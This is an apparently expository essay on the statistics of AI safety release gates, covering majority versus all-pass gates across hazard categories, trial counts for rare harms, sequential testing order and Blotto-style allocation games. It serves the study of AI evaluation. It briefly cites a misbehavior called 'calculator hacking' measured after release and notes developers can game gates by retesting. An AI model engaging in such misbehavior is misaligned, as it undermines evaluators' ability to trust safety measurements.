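A category is safe if its failure rate is below the threshold. When a developer tests five categories and at least three pass, even the modest conclusion that at least three are safe is wrong more often than the individual tests' error rates would suggest.

Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a category that is just over the threshold. The gate is most likely to open wrongly when exactly two of the five categories are safe and always pass. One false pass among the other three is then enough to open it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If only one category is safe, the gate needs two false passes, which has a probability of 1.4%. If none is safe, it needs three, and the probability falls to 0.1%.

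Statisticians call this kind of claim a partial conjunction, following Benjamini and Heller's *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses* (2008). *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* (2021) defines the partial conjunction null for *n* null hypotheses as the hypothesis that at most *r* − 1 of them are false. In the hazard example, the null hypothesis for each category is that the category is unsafe, so rejecting the partial conjunction null with *r* = 3 means concluding that at least three categories are safe.

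To keep the error of this conclusion at or below 5%, the developer can test each category at an error rate of 5% divided by *n* − *k* + 1, which is 3 for a three-of-five gate. If fewer than *k* categories are safe, at least *n* − *k* + 1 are unsafe. In any group of *n* − *k* + 1 unsafe categories, at least one must falsely pass for the gate to open, because the other *k* − 1 categories are too few to open it. The chance of that is at most the sum of the group's individual error rates, even if the results are correlated.

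Each category must then have a false-pass rate of at most 1.67%, which takes 408 trials without a failure. That makes 2,040 trials in all, and the chance of releasing a model with a true rate of 0.1% in every category falls from 0.89 to 0.79.

The corrected claim still doesn't identify which three categories are safe. To name every category that passed with 95% confidence that none is a false pass, the developer should divide the 5% by five, which requires 459 trials per category. In genetics, partial conjunctions are sometimes used to test whether a genetic variant is associated with a trait in at least a given number of studies. The count is useful there because all the studies test for the same association, and finding it repeatedly makes it more believable. The five hazard categories cover different harms, so a count of the safe ones is much less useful.

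### Why an all-pass gate needs no correction

Requiring every test to pass calls for no correction for multiple testing. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considers a buyer whose upholstery fabric has to meet separate standards for strength, colorfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property with a 5% chance of passing one that falls short, and accepts the fabric only if every property passes. If the fabric is unacceptable, at least one property falls short. The buyer can't accept the fabric unless that property passes its test, so the chance of accepting it is at most 5%. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

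The proof requires no assumption about how the results are related, which is useful for hazard categories because nobody knows their correlations well. Berger also shows that the error reaches 5% in the limit where one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. A language model with good safeguards in every category but one would be such a case.

The same reasoning applies if the developer names three categories in advance and requires all three to pass. The developer then needs only 299 trials for each and, if they pass, can claim that those three are safe. If it instead tests all five and then names the three that passed, it is choosing the categories with the luckiest results and needs a correction again.

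Correcting for multiple tests can also lead to more bad releases when a developer applies the correction to the wrong rule. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the rule that tested for significant harm released a bad update 92.7% of the time with one slice and 99.7% of the time with 32. The rule used the usual correction, dividing its 5% error rate among the slices, which made harm on any one slice harder to detect.

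The all-pass gate often rejects safe models, as the release probability of 0.22 shows. Much of this comes from allowing no failures. If the developer allows two failures in 628 trials per category, a model with a true rate of 0.1% everywhere passes all five categories 88% of the time. This takes 3,140 trials, about 50% more than the corrected majority gate, but it gives a somewhat better chance of release and supports a claim about every category. However, it works only if the model is well below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.5% everywhere, half the permitted level, would pass all five less than 1% of the time.

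Neither gate protects against a developer adjusting a failed model and retesting it until some version passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search over 100 candidate models that were all slightly too harmful. Releasing any candidate that passed an uncorrected test led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time, and dividing the allowed error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. They recommend treating a repair after a failed test as a new attempt, with new test data or a retesting plan fixed in advance. If a developer tests dozens of versions during training, the repeated attempts may add more risk of a harmful release than the number of hazard categories does.

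### A true claim about a dangerous model

Even if the developer has made every correction and is right that at least three categories are safe, the model may still be dangerous. In the following table, categories pass independently, each safe one 95% of the time and each dangerous one 5%.

| Dangerous categories | "At least three are safe" | Release, majority gate | Release, all-pass gate |
|---|---|---|---|
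| 0 | True | 99.9% | 77% |
| 1 | True | 98.7% | 4.1% |
| 2 | True | 87% | 0.2% |
| 3 | False | 13% | 0.01% |
| 4 | False | 1.3% | under 0.01% |

With two dangerous categories, the model passes the majority gate and is released 87% of the time. Every one of these releases is unsafe, because the model is over the threshold in at least one category, yet the gate's claim is true each time. In 89% of them, the model failed the tests in both dangerous categories and the developer released it with those failures on record, so bad luck in testing is rarely the cause.

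More testing makes this worse. If the tests were perfect, so that safe categories always passed and dangerous ones never did, the majority gate would always release a model with three safe categories and two dangerous ones, while the all-pass gate would never release it. A developer therefore can't reduce unsafe releases under a majority gate just by spending more on measurement. It would have to repair the dangerous categories, but the gate gives it no incentive to do so once the other three have passed.

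The table also suggests that a majority gate is fairly reliable at stopping models that are dangerous in most categories. If the five categories were rough measures of a single underlying danger, passing most of them would be reasonable evidence about that danger, and the gate could tolerate one or two bad measurements. This justification doesn't hold when each category is a separate way to cause a catastrophe.

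### Voting in hardware

Majority rules have a good reputation in safety engineering. A nuclear power station, for example, can have three channels that monitor the reactor and a voting device that shuts the reactor down when two of them signal a fault. If one channel fails, the other two can still trigger a shutdown.

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) uses failure-free tests of a voting system's channels to bound the chance that the whole system fails when needed. The system fails only if two channels fail together, so the bound depends on the pair with the fewest tests, and an equal split is best for any such system. If engineers divide 3,000 tests equally among three channels with different software, every pair has 2,000 tests, and the chance of system failure is at most 0.15% with 95% confidence. If they run 100, 100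 and 2,800 tests, the least-tested pair has 200, and the bound rises to 1.5%.

Some systems have no such redundancy and fail if any part fails. The bound then depends only on the least-tested part, so the same two ways of dividing 3,000 tests would give bounds of 0.3% and 3%. Hazard categories are like these systems, because one dangerous category is enough to cause harm.

The division of tests doesn't matter if all three channels run identical software and receive the same inputs, because they fail on the same inputs and a test of one is a test of all. A developer who uses one set of safeguards for every hazard category can't justify counting trials in one category toward the others on the same grounds, because the argument requires the channels to fail together every time. Hazard categories involve different requests, and a safeguard that recognizes a request for an exploit may miss one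 about growing a virus. Even if results were correlated across categories, that would not justify counting the trials together.

### Common harms and rare ones

The threshold has been 1% so far, which may be far too high for a grave hazard. If a million people ask for dangerous help, a model that gives it once in a hundred attempts will give it about ten thousand times. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rate the developer wants to rule out.

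Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is dangerous, given a fixed testing budget. For a benchmark, Kaur compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is *p* with the hypothesis that it is half of *p*. If *n* independent trials show no harm, the odds in favor of the higher rate are multiplied by

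[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1%, a clean result on all of them cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If *p* is 0.1%, it cuts them by a factor of only about 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. The table below gives the number of clean trials needed at four harm rates.

| | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
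| False-pass rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of the higher rate cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of the higher rate cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on the stakes. Kaur shows that if releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing, the developer should release it only after testing cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of a hundred. Kaur assumes that nobody could run more than 100,000 independent trials, and finds that a benchmark can't even halve those odds when the harm rate is below about 0.0014%. Nobody knows whether the harm rates for biological or nuclear weapons are that low, and Kaur doesn't claim that they are.

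A majority gate looks considerably worse when the graver hazards have stricter thresholds. Suppose three categories have a threshold of 1% and two graver ones have a threshold of 0.01%. Certifying all five would take 60,809 trials, but certifying the first three would take only 897. A majority gate would let the developer skip the two graver categories, which account for more than 98% of the trials.

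Kaur also compares these requirements with eight widely used evaluation suites. Seven have the 299 prompts needed at a 1% harm rate, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%; the largest has 2,100. Comparing two models takes more prompts than certifying one. If a new model halves its predecessor's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement, and an 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. The audit uses only the size of each suite and assumes the harm rates, so it can't show which suite is better. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers: the relevant part of XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The audit still supports the narrower conclusion that public test sets are too small to rule out rare harms.

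### When trials are not independent

All of these numbers depend on the trials being approximately independent, and often they aren't. Many benchmark prompts share a template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. For groups of *g* prompts with a correlation of ρ within each group, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*g* − 1)ρ to get an effective number of trials. With 25 prompts in each group and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a developer would need about 1,017 prompts to get the equivalent of 299 independent trials. Kaur warns that the correction is rough for small rates, but it is at least in the right direction.

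Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, for example, lets readers work out a failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is closer to what matters to users. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in total, and found that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. It didn't report how many of the responses were harmful.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) build the assessor's doubts that the tests are independent into the calculation, and derive conservative bounds on the probability of failure for software that has passed all its tests. That seems preferable to assuming independence, though the assessor then has to state how strong those doubts are.

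Expert red-teaming raises the same problem. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the previous answers, has made one attempt to break the model, so Kaur would count the campaign as one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different expert or a new random seed.

### Evidence other than more trials

If a harm is too rare to detect in a feasible number of trials, the developer can try to make each trial more informative. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous drop ninefold, about as much as from 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if it would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. These figures are invented, and real ones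 are hard to get because a developer would have to run the campaign against one model it knows to be dangerous and another it knows to be acceptable.

Another approach deliberately makes rare harmful answers more common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most predictable response, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request. They then altered each model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples,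 where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers.

This seems to get around the limit on ordinary trials, at least for a given request. But the result is only an estimate, which may be poor if the altered model rarely gives the kinds of harmful answer that the original would. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so even a good estimate for one request can't be relied on for another. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

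A developer can also test a new model on realistic conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next response. They aimed to detect new kinds of misbehavior at rates down to about 0.003%. When the rate of a known misbehavior changed by at least half after release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for a behavior they call "calculator hacking", it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. The method is best suited to misbehavior in ordinary use, where very few users are trying to build a weapon. Williams and colleagues still regard deliberate stress tests as crucial for rare and extreme risks.

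Nuclear regulators have long asked for more than a count of successful tests. At the Sizewell B power station in Britain, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support, with 99% confidence, a claim that the computerized protection system would fail less than once in a thousand demands. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, British regulators also require a developer to show that it built such a system to the relevant standards. The protection system was an easier case than a language model, because engineers could list the kinds of emergency it might face and nobody was inventing new ones to defeat it. For a biological hazard category, similar evidence might be that the model lacks some necessary knowledge, or that only vetted users can reach the dangerous capability. A release gate would have to require that evidence for the biological category specifically, because under a majority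 gate a developer could avoid producing it by passing three other categories.

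## Testing in sequence: which category first and when to stop

A developer can test one category at a time, instead of committing its whole budget up front, and stop when the remaining categories can no longer change the decision. With *n* categories and a gate that needs *k* passes, that happens after *k* passes or *n* − *k* + 1 failures, so the three-of-five gate takes at least three tests and at most five. If each category gives the same result whenever the developer tests it, the order doesn't affect whether the gate opens, but it does affect the cost of testing and which categories go untested.

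### The best order

Computer scientists call this problem *k*-of-*n* testing, and it also comes up in checking computer chips and diagnosing patients. It has an exact solution if the results are independent and the tester knows each test's cost and pass probability. *The Stochastic Score Classification Problem* (Gkenosis, Grammel and colleagues, 2018) credits the solution to Salloum, Ben-Dov and Breuer and explains why it works.

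Let *c*ᵢ be the cost of testing category *i*. If the developer knew that the gate would open, it would only have to demonstrate *k* passes. The cheapest way to do that is to test in increasing order of *c*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, which favors cheap tests that are likely to pass. If it knew that the gate would stay shut, it would test in increasing order of *c*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ), which favors cheap tests that are likely to fail. The developer doesn't know which list to follow, so it takes the first *k* categories on the pass list and the first *n* − *k* + 1 on the fail list. Together these groups have *n* + 1 entries, but there are only *n* categories, so at least one category is in both. The developer tests that one, then repeats the procedure with the categories that are left.

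The rule works because demonstrating *k* passes takes at least *k* tests. If the model qualifies for release, the first *k* tests on the pass list are therefore needed anyway, and the developer can run them in any order at no extra cost. If it doesn't qualify, the same is true of the first *n* − *k* + 1 tests on the fail list, so a category in both groups is a best first test in either case. As a result, a developer that knew the outcome in advance, but still had to prove it, would save nothing on average.

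If all five categories cost the same to test, the pass list for the example is A, B, C, D, E and the fail list is the reverse. The first three on each are A, B, C and E, D, C, so the developer starts with C. If C passes, it needs two more passes from the other four, and the rule picks B. If C fails, it needs three more, and the rule picks D. On average the developer needs 2.18 more tests after C passes and 2.72 more after C fails, so the expected total is

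1 + 0.6 × 2.18 + 0.4 × 2.72 ≈ 3.40.

Costs can easily change the order. If C cost over 20% more than each of the others, D would replace C in the first part of the pass list, and the developer would test D first.

The following table compares this order with some alternatives.

| Way of testing | Categories tested, on average | Releases with E untested | Releases with any category untested |
|---|---|---|---|
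| Best order, adapting to results | 3.40 | 94% | 94% |
| Easiest first (A, B, C, D, E) | 3.73 | 94% | 94% |
| A, B and C together, then D and E together if needed | 3.97 | 66% | 66% |
| Hardest first (E, D, C, B, A) | 4.21 | 0% | 47% |
| Hardest first, no release until all five are tested | 4.64 | 0% | 0% |
| All five, whatever the results | 5.00 | 0% | 0% |

Easiest first is the best fixed order here, so choosing each test based on earlier results saves only about 9%. *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions* (Nielsen, Rohwedder and Schewior, 2025) shows that in other cases the best fixed order can cost up to twice as much as the best adaptive one, or up to one and a half times as much if every test costs the same.

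Testing in sequence also takes longer. If each category needs two weeks, the best order takes nearly seven weeks on average, while a developer with separate teams for each hazard could test all five in two weeks. Since the decision always requires at least three results, the developer could instead test A, B and C at once, then D and E together only if the first three are a mix of passes and fails. This takes about three weeks and 3.97 tests on average, which may be better when the release date is close.

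### What early stopping leaves out

With the best order, the developer tests E only 27% of the time. This includes every case in which the model is not released, so the developer mostly tests E when release is already in doubt. Of the models that are released, 94% have not been tested on E, and four out of five of those would have failed it.

In two-thirds of releases, the developer tests C, B and A, all three pass, and it stops. It can then truthfully announce that the model passed every test it was given. If the developer had tested all five categories, the model would still have passed the majority needed for release, but any failures in D and E would have been on record for users and regulators.

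An all-pass gate doesn't have this problem, because early stopping saves tests only on models that the gate blocks, and every released model has results in all five categories. The fail list contributes only its first category, E, so the developer tests E first and continues through D, C, B and A until one fails. This takes 1.4 tests on average, because models usually fail E.

A majority gate can get the same coverage if the tester may stop early after enough failures but must complete every test before declaring a pass. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) calls this conservative testing. The paper motivates it with quality control, where a factory discards items with too many defects but needs to know about every defect in the items it keeps so that it can repair them. This is also a good reason to use conservative testing for hazards.

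The best order for conservative testing follows the whole fail list, because only failures can end testing early. In the example, this order takes 4.64 tests on average, which is 36% more than the best order without the condition. It is only 7% less than testing everything, since a released model always takes five tests and a blocked one takes about 3.4. Testing the easiest categories first would still take 4.97 tests on average. Even without the extra condition, testing the hardest categories first guarantees results for E, D and C, and the categories it skips are the ones most likely to pass. If a regulator could control only the order of testing, requiring hardest first would be an easy improvement.

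The 2011 paper is mainly about a factory with a steady stream of items and a separate machine for each test. A developer with many model versions and a specialist team for each hazard is in a similar position. Suppose one team can assess one version a week and passes half of them, another can assess two a week and passes a quarter, and a single failure blocks a version. If the developer sends every version to the faster team first, it can process two a week. If it sends a quarter of them to the slower team first, it can process about 2.3, because both teams are then fully occupied. For conservative testing, the paper proves that any schedule that keeps every team fully occupied is optimal. The proof doesn't apply to ordinary *k*-of-*n* testing, where a busy team may be running tests that a better order would have avoided.

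### When the pass probabilities are uncertain

The best order depends on pass probabilities that the developer has only estimated. Tan and Nagarajan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, assume the developer knows only a range for each probability. They consider only fixed orders and judge each by its expected cost when every probability takes the least favorable value in its range.

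When all tests cost the same and the gate requires more than half the categories to pass, their rule starts with the category whose range has the lowest upper end. They prove that this rule's worst-case expected cost is at most twice that of the best fixed order. The proof works because one of the two ways to finish, by enough passes or by enough failures, takes at least half of the tests, so the planner can ignore it and lose at most a factor of two.

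When release requires only a bare majority, every order meets this guarantee. With five categories, reaching three passes or three failures takes at least three tests and at most five, so any order is within a factor of two of the best. The rule can also do worse than testing the easiest categories first. If each estimate for A to E may be wrong by up to four percentage points, the rule gives the order E, D, C, B, A, which takes 4.21 tests on average when the estimates are exactly right. Easiest first takes at most 3.85 on average, even with the least favorable errors. The guarantee is more useful for a stricter gate, such as eight passes out of ten, where three failures can end testing early.

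For unequal costs, Tan and Nagarajan compare the range of the expected number of passes with the number the gate requires. If the range is clearly above or below that number, the developer can use an ordinary fixed order based on the lower or upper ends of the probability ranges. If the outcome is unclear, they recommend testing the cheapest categories first and ignoring the probabilities. In the example, the same errors give between 2.95 and 3.35 expected passes, so the second case applies. The guarantee weakens as the probability ranges approach zero or one. The paper is purely theoretical, and a developer with five categories can compare all 120 fixed orders on a laptop anyway.

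Dependence between categories is probably a more serious problem. In the earlier example where safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak, a failure in C raises the chance that they are weak from 50% to 75% and lowers D's pass probability from 50% to 40%. The developer should recalculate the remaining probabilities before choosing the next category. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews two decades of work on testing in sequence, most of which assumes independence, and lists a practical model of dependence as an open problem. The review also covers tests that can give the wrong answer. In one version for *k*-of-*n* systems, the tester continues until the chance of a wrong conclusion is low enough or there is nothing left to test. This version is closer to a developer's situation, since three observed passes may include a false one.

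### Stopping within a category

The developer can also stop partway through a category's trials. Under the earlier plan of 299 trials without a failure, a category can no longer pass after its first failure, so stopping there doesn't change the chance of a false pass. Testing would then take about 20 trials on average for a model with a true failure rate of 5%, about 95 for a rate of 1%, and about 259 for a rate of 0.1%. Safe categories therefore take more trials to test than dangerous ones. The classical rule for ordering categories doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a test takes the same number of trials whatever the result.

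Stopping early for a pass is riskier. If a developer checked the observed failure rate after every trial and stopped as soon as it was below the threshold, a model that failed one trial in ten would pass on its first trial 90% of the time.

### Which category gets the next trial

A developer can also switch between categories, using the results so far to choose where to run the next trial. This is a type of bandit problem. In *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) study a version in which the total number of trials is fixed and the aim is to determine which options have averages above a threshold. They compare this to an exam, and the more familiar problem of finding the best option to a contest.

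Their method, called APT, first runs one trial of each option. It then calculates an index for each,

√(trials so far) × (distance of the observed rate from the threshold + tolerance),

and gives the next trial to the option with the lowest index. The tolerance is a margin around the threshold within which a mistake doesn't matter. The index is roughly proportional to the number of standard errors between the observed rate and the threshold, so a low value means that the developer is still unsure on which side the category lies.

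Suppose that the threshold is 5%, the tolerance is half a percentage point, and the developer has these results after 600 trials:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials so far | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Failures | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Observed failure rate | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5.5% | 12% |
| APT index, in percentage points | 45 | 35 | 15 | **14.1** | 75 |
| Share of trials in a long test | 3% | 5% | 28% | 63% | 1% |
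| Trials needed to settle the category | 25 | 87 | 1,536 | 8,316 | 86 |

D's index is √200 × (0.5 + 0.5), or 14.1, so D gets the next trial even though it has already had twice as many as any other category. If the model behaves well in that trial, D's index falls to 13.8 and D gets the following trial too. If the model fails, D's observed rate rises to 6.0% and its index to 20.8, and the following trial goes to C.

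The last two rows assume that the true rates equal the observed ones. In a long test, APT gives each category a number of trials roughly inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the threshold, with the tolerance added to that distance before squaring. In the last row, a category counts as settled when its rate is two standard errors from the threshold, only a rough standard for low rates like A's.

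Locatelli and colleagues prove that the chance of misclassifying any option falls exponentially as the number of trials grows, and that no method can improve on the rate of decline by more than a constant factor. But the constants are so large that, with the rates in the table, their upper bound on the chance of a mistake is uninformative for budgets under a million trials, so a developer can't use it to decide how many trials to run. APT doesn't require knowing the budget or the difficulty of the categories in advance, and it works equally well if each category has its own threshold. The 2024 paper *LinearAPT* extends the approach to options with shared features, where a trial of one also gives information about others. That might suit hazard categories that rely on the same safeguards.

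APT has some weaknesses for hazard testing. It starts with a single trial per category, and if the model fails that trial, the observed failure rate is 100% and the index is 95.5. A category with no failures would need about 300 trials to reach the same index, so one unlucky result could leave a category neglected for most of the test. A larger first batch would mostly prevent this. APT also runs most of its trials in categories near the threshold, where a mistake usually matters least. Setting the tolerance to two percentage points lowers D's long-run share from 63% to 46%. APT only measures how often known tests produce failures, unlike red-teaming methods that search for new ones.

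APT counts one misclassified category as a failure of the whole test, but a majority gate doesn't require the developer to classify every category. If A, B and C have the rates in the table, the developer can classify all three with about 1,650 trials and release the model. Classifying D as well would take another 8,300 trials. A developer interested only in release would therefore ignore the category that APT ranks first and run its next trials on C, which is more likely to provide the third pass.

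D would then remain unresolved after 200 trials. Eleven failures in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to nearly 10%, so the model might be comfortably within the limit for that hazard or at almost twice the limit. Under an all-pass gate, D could also remain unresolved, because E alone would block the model. But if the developer then repaired E, it would have to resolve D before releasing the model, which the majority gate would never require.

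## Allocation games: winning a majority against an opponent

The calculations so far don't include anyone working against the developer, such as an independent red team trying to block a release or someone trying to misuse the model afterward. Game theorists study such contests with the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921. Two sides each divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it.

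A predictable division is easy to beat. Mazur (2017), in *A Partial Solution to Continuous Blotto*, points out that a colonel who knew the enemy's plan could give up one front and win all the others by a single soldier each. Players therefore have to choose their divisions at random. In another version of the game, the larger force doesn't always win. A side that spends *x* on a contest against an opponent's *y* wins it with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). This version is closer to testing, where effort makes a good result more likely but rarely certain. Players with similar budgets usually don't need to randomize in it.

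### Winning the most or winning enough

A player may want to win as much as possible in total, or only to win a majority. *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2017) compares the two aims in a lottery game with four prizes worth 35, 30, 25 and 10 points. Each player has 120 tokens to divide. If both want the highest expected total, then in equilibrium (where neither can gain by changing only their own division) they spend in proportion to value, which means 42, 36, 30 and 12 tokens. If both want more than half of the points, they should spend 40 on each of the three larger prizes and nothing on the smallest. The smallest prize can't affect who wins, because any two of the larger prizes make a majority and one of them plus the smallest never does.

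The two aims lead to different allocations here because the prizes differ in value. With five equal prizes, an even split would serve both. A majority gate also counts every category equally, but the aims can still lead to different allocations because a developer's categories differ in how likely they are to pass. In the A to E example, suppose the gain from a step of effort is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). A developer that wanted as many passes as possible would put the step into D, where it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of passing, compared with 4.8 for C. If it wanted three passes, it would choose C instead, because C's result decides the release more often.

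*Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues, 2019) studies plans that maximize the chance of winning at least a set number of points, just as a US presidential candidate needs at least 270 electoral votes. In one example, a player with four troops faces an opponent with six, who also wins ties. Three battlefields are worth 5 points each and a fourth is worth 10, and the weaker player wants at least 10 points. Two times in five, this player sends all four troops to the large battlefield. Otherwise, the player sends two troops to a randomly chosen small battlefield and one to each of the other two small ones. This reaches 10 points at least 40% of the time, whatever the opponent does. Each of these divisions leaves at least one battlefield empty, which does the player no harm as long as only the target matters.

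Behnezhad and colleagues also show that a computer can efficiently find nearly optimal plans for either aim when the player mixes only a few divisions. This helps a campaign that has to prepare each plan in advance.

### Campaigning where the result is decided

Election campaigns are the best-studied majority contests. Lake (1979), in *A New Campaign Resource Allocation Model*, assumes two candidates with equal budgets who each want to maximize their probability of winning. He finds that they should spend in proportion to the Banzhaf index, which gives large states a disproportionate share of the money in American presidential elections. According to Bartels (1985), in *Resource Allocation in a Presidential Campaign*, Lake's analysis resembles an earlier one by Steven Brams and Morton Davis, except that they assumed candidates wanted the largest share of the popular vote.

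The lottery version shows why the Banzhaf index appears. If a side spends *x*ᵢ on contest *i* and wins it with probability *p*, one more unit of spending raises that probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)/*x*ᵢ. Multiplying this by the pivotal probability, the chance that contest *i* decides the overall outcome, gives the increase in the side's chance of overall victory. In equilibrium both sides divide their budgets in the same proportions, so *p* is the same in every contest. Each side's last unit of spending must also be equally useful in every contest, so *x*ᵢ is proportional to the pivotal probability. With equal budgets, *p* is one half, and the pivotal probabilities are proportional to the Banzhaf index.

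*Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2015), an earlier paper with the same main title as the experiment, extends the result to unequal budgets. In its five-contest example, one contest is worth 3 points and the other four are worth 1 each. The large contest has 43% of the points, but with equal budgets each side should spend 64% of its budget there. If one side has twice the other's budget, the paper's formula gives 62% for both, close to the 64% that the Banzhaf index would still give.

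Players also put extra effort into large battlefields in the original game, where whoever spends more on a battlefield always wins it. Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues (2015) study games in which a player needs either the one large battlefield and any small one, or all the small ones. In equilibrium, players on average put a larger share of their budgets into the large battlefield than its share of the total value.

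Every category counts equally toward a majority gate, so a model with equally weighted districts is a closer match. In *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, Snyder (1989) models two parties competing for legislative seats. The parties have no fixed budget, but they bear the cost of what they spend. He compares parties that maximize their expected number of seats with parties that maximize their chance of a majority, and finds that their behavior can differ qualitatively as well as in degree.

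Actual campaigns seem to concentrate on the contests most likely to decide the election. In *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections*, Strömberg (2002) recommends spending more in states that are likely to decide the Electoral College and also have very close races. These conditions resemble two quantities in a developer's calculation: the probability that a category is pivotal and how much its result responds to effort. In *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (Strömberg, 2008), the correlation between the model's equilibrium visits to each state and the candidates' actual visits was 0.9 in both 2000 and 2004. Candidates could have behaved this way without calculating pivotal probabilities, since polls and electoral votes would lead them to many of the same states.

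The opposite policy is to campaign everywhere. The Democratic National Committee adopted a "50-state strategy" in 2005, arguing that money spent in a hopeless state would strengthen the party there for later elections. Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Is the 50-State Strategy Optimal?*, model two successive elections in which part of the advantage from spending carries over. They find that parties sometimes still spend nothing in states where one side has a head start. In the second election, if the head start is worth 60% of the value of winning the state, each party spends nothing there 60% of the time. The parties in the model maximize the total value of the states they win, net of spending, because the majority version was still unsolved.

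A developer could make the same argument for working on a category it expects to fail, since better safeguards may carry over to its next model. Kovenock and Roberson's result suggests that a developer interested only in release may neglect the category despite this future benefit.

### What people do in the laboratory

The campaign evidence comes from professionals whose aims nobody could vary. Duffy and Matros varied players' aims in an experiment with 144 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each student played 20 rounds under a majority rule and 20 under a total rule, against an opponent drawn at random each round from the same group of six. Under the majority rule, the winner of a round earned $20 and the loser nothing. Under the total rule, each point was worth 20 cents. Half of the students played for the prizes described above, and the rest for prizes worth 45, 25, 20 and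 10 points. All had to pass a quiz on the lottery before starting. The experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen round under each rule, plus $5 for attending.

With the second set of prizes, the 45-point prize plus any other makes a majority, and so do the three smaller prizes together. The 10-point prize is therefore decisive just as often as the 25-point prize. The table compares the equilibrium with what the students did on average.

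| Aim | Prizes | Predicted tokens | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 35, 30, 25, 10 | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 34.7, 45.1, 35.9, 4.3 |
| Total | 35, 30, 25, 10 | 42, 36, 30, 12 | 44.6, 39.7, 27.7, 8.0 |
| Majority | 45, 25, 20, 10 | 60, 20, 20, 20 | 58.9, 22.7, 19.4, 18.9 |
| Total | 45, 25, 20, 10 | 54, 30, 24, 12 | 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 |

The 10-point prize is the most informative. Under the total rule, students put 8 or 9 tokens on it in both sets. Under the majority rule, they put about 4 on it when it could never matter and about 19 when it could. They evidently noticed when it was decisive, even though its value never changed.

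The students did not fully follow the theory. In three of the four conditions, average bids differed from equilibrium by more than chance would explain. When the 10-point prize could not help win a majority, students still bid on it 57% of the time, and 54% of the time in the last five rounds. They also bid too much on the 30-point prize, perhaps because they expected opponents to concentrate on the prizes worth 35 or 25. Individual bids varied much more than the averages. Regression estimates for the first set of prizes put a typical bid about 17 tokens away from equilibrium under the majority rule and about 13 under the total rule. Duffy and Matros suggest that it is harder to work out which prizes are decisive than to bid in proportion to value.

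Experience helped only slowly, possibly because mistakes cost little money. With the first set of prizes, a player who made the average majority bids would beat an equilibrium player about 48.4% of the time, 1.6 percentage points less than a perfect player. That difference is worth 32 cents on a $20 prize. A student who did badly in a few rounds would also have had trouble telling a poor division from bad luck.

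A developer has more at stake than the students did and more time to think, but its problem is harder. The students knew exactly how tokens affected their chances, and their contests differed only in value. Duffy and Matros leave two cases to future research, contests that favor one side from the outset and rules that require more than a simple majority, and both would be closer to a release gate. So far, the experiment supports the modest prediction that people who need only a majority will move effort away from contests that can't affect whether they get one, but won't calculate the best division accurately.

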